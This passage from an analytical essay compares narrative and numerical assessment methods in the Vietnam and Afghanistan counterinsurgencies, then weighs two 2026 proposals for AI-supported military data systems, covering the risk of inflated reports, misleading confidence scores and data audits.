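Local judgement can also be biased. White describes commanders under tremendous pressure to show results, and that pressure can distort a written assessment as easily as a table of figures. Downes-Martin adds that officers tend to carry into their analysis the optimism they need to lead troops. He wanted each headquarters to appoint people to argue the opposite case. That would help most if they could read the original reports and did not depend on the officer they contradicted for promotion.

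Prose is also harder to audit than numbers. An auditor can show that a claim of 12 attacks is false, but almost no evidence could disprove "security has improved noticeably." Prose is useful only if someone reads it, and the narrative reports in Vietnam seldom had readers.

Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, reached the opposite conclusion from Connable and asked for a system like the Hamlet Evaluation System to track the population's attitudes in the same places over many years. He also complained that ISAF, the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, chose to publicise figures on attacks started by the enemy because they showed the most favourable trend.

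Bithorn is right that a separate essay on each district makes long comparisons difficult. But a headquarters could still publicise only the favourable results of a standard questionnaire. The original worksheet also produced inflated results and didn't cover residents' opinions.

One method used in Afghanistan fell between the two. Staff asked villagers the same four questions everywhere: whether the village's population had changed in the past year, what the village's most important problems were, who could solve them and what should be done first. White reported that many users found the method helpful, though others complained that the interviews affected the answers and that the data were hard to manage. A 2012 study by the US Agency for International Development concluded that the method had not solved the assessment problem.

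In September 2011, ISAF's commander ordered a "revolutionary" redesign of its assessment system. *A best practice for assessment in counterinsurgency* (Schroden, 2014) describes one part of the new system as narrative, analytic answers to a set of strategic questions. Schroden judged that the system met the commander's needs. But in 2012 an adviser at the coalition's operational headquarters told White that he still didn't think it was measuring stability in the right way. Both could be right, since a system that suits the top commander may be of little use in a district.

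White's main finding was that none of the new methods he examined was being used as its designers had intended. The mission was unclear, several chains of command worked in the same area, and people left before they had mastered the method. These organisational failures would probably have damaged even a good questionnaire or essay, so his finding makes it hard to favour either side.

Schroden proposed in 2011 that the military stop making assessments until it had fixed its doctrine and training. Commanders would still have had to decide where to send troops, with even less record of their reasons. It would be more practical to ask every district the same few factual questions and attach a written assessment that cites its evidence. Headquarters could compare the districts' answers, and auditors could check a random selection of the facts in the written assessments.

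### Proposals for AI systems in 2026

Two American studies from the summer of 2026 consider how to design systems that combine such material. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) wrote *Beyond Targeting* for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They think the main obstacle is access to data, since software much like what they propose is already in use at delivery companies such as FedEx.

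Much of what a planner needs is in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep for themselves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a squadron with two aircraft that can carry the right missile and two pilots free to fly them. Only the squadron's own files show whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile. The people who hold such data often hesitate to share it because others may misread it or find mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these concerns reasonable, but they want the data's owners to help design the shared system.

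Pfaff's Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data* (2026) focuses more on when a commander should trust the output. A good track record is a fair reason to trust software that identifies tanks, because a person can check its answers against the picture. It is a weaker reason to trust software that recommends plans or predicts what the enemy intends, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed by coincidence.

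Pfaff therefore wants to judge the people, software and data as one system, by how well it fits its surroundings in three respects. Representational fit is whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand, inferential fit is whether it helps staff form plausible explanations, and adaptive fit is whether feedback improves decisions over time. He divides the data into layers, from slowly changing background such as maps and policy to live sensor readings. Each person, place or thing would have one record that collects the data about it from every layer.

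| Problem | Pfaff | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
|---|---|---|
| One office has the right information and another never sees it | Links it through a common record | Puts it in a shared store |
| Staff retype figures or use an old version | Some help from common records | Strong help |
| Commanders take a guess for a fact | Makes uncertainty visible | Relies on better interfaces and training |
| Units exaggerate results | Exposes some contradictions | Exposes some contradictions |
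| Nobody recorded the event | Little help without new collection | Little help without new collection |

Both proposals could have helped in the case of the Minab school, where an analyst's correct note never reached the target database. A shared record for the building would have put the note next to the false label, though someone would still have had to act on it.

They would do less about inflated claims. Pfaff's adaptive fit depends on feedback, and if that feedback comes from crews who exaggerate, the system may seem to improve when only the reported results have improved. Suppose reported success rises from 60 to 70 per cent after an army adopts new software. If a yearly audit shows that the true rate was 57 per cent both before and after, the software has not improved results, though it may have changed how crews report them.

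A confidence score may not warn the commander that an output is wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. They also expect people who believe the software "already cross-checks everything" to check less. If a model was trained on inflated reports, its score may accurately estimate the probability that a unit will claim success rather than the probability that it will succeed.

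Wider access may even create inflation where there was none. A squadron has little reason to inflate its entries in a spreadsheet that only its own mechanics use. If headquarters starts to use that spreadsheet to assign missions, money or praise, the squadron's commander has a reason to care how the entries look. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the weight on the data has risen from zero, and a model trained on the old entries would process the new ones as if they were no more inflated.

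This is a practical concern because Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the whole department in January 2026 to open up its data for AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also recommend placing data and evaluation support teams at the major commands. Those teams could audit samples of the data before and after a spreadsheet goes into the shared system, starting with pilot qualifications and ammunition stocks, which an inspector can check without entering enemy territory.
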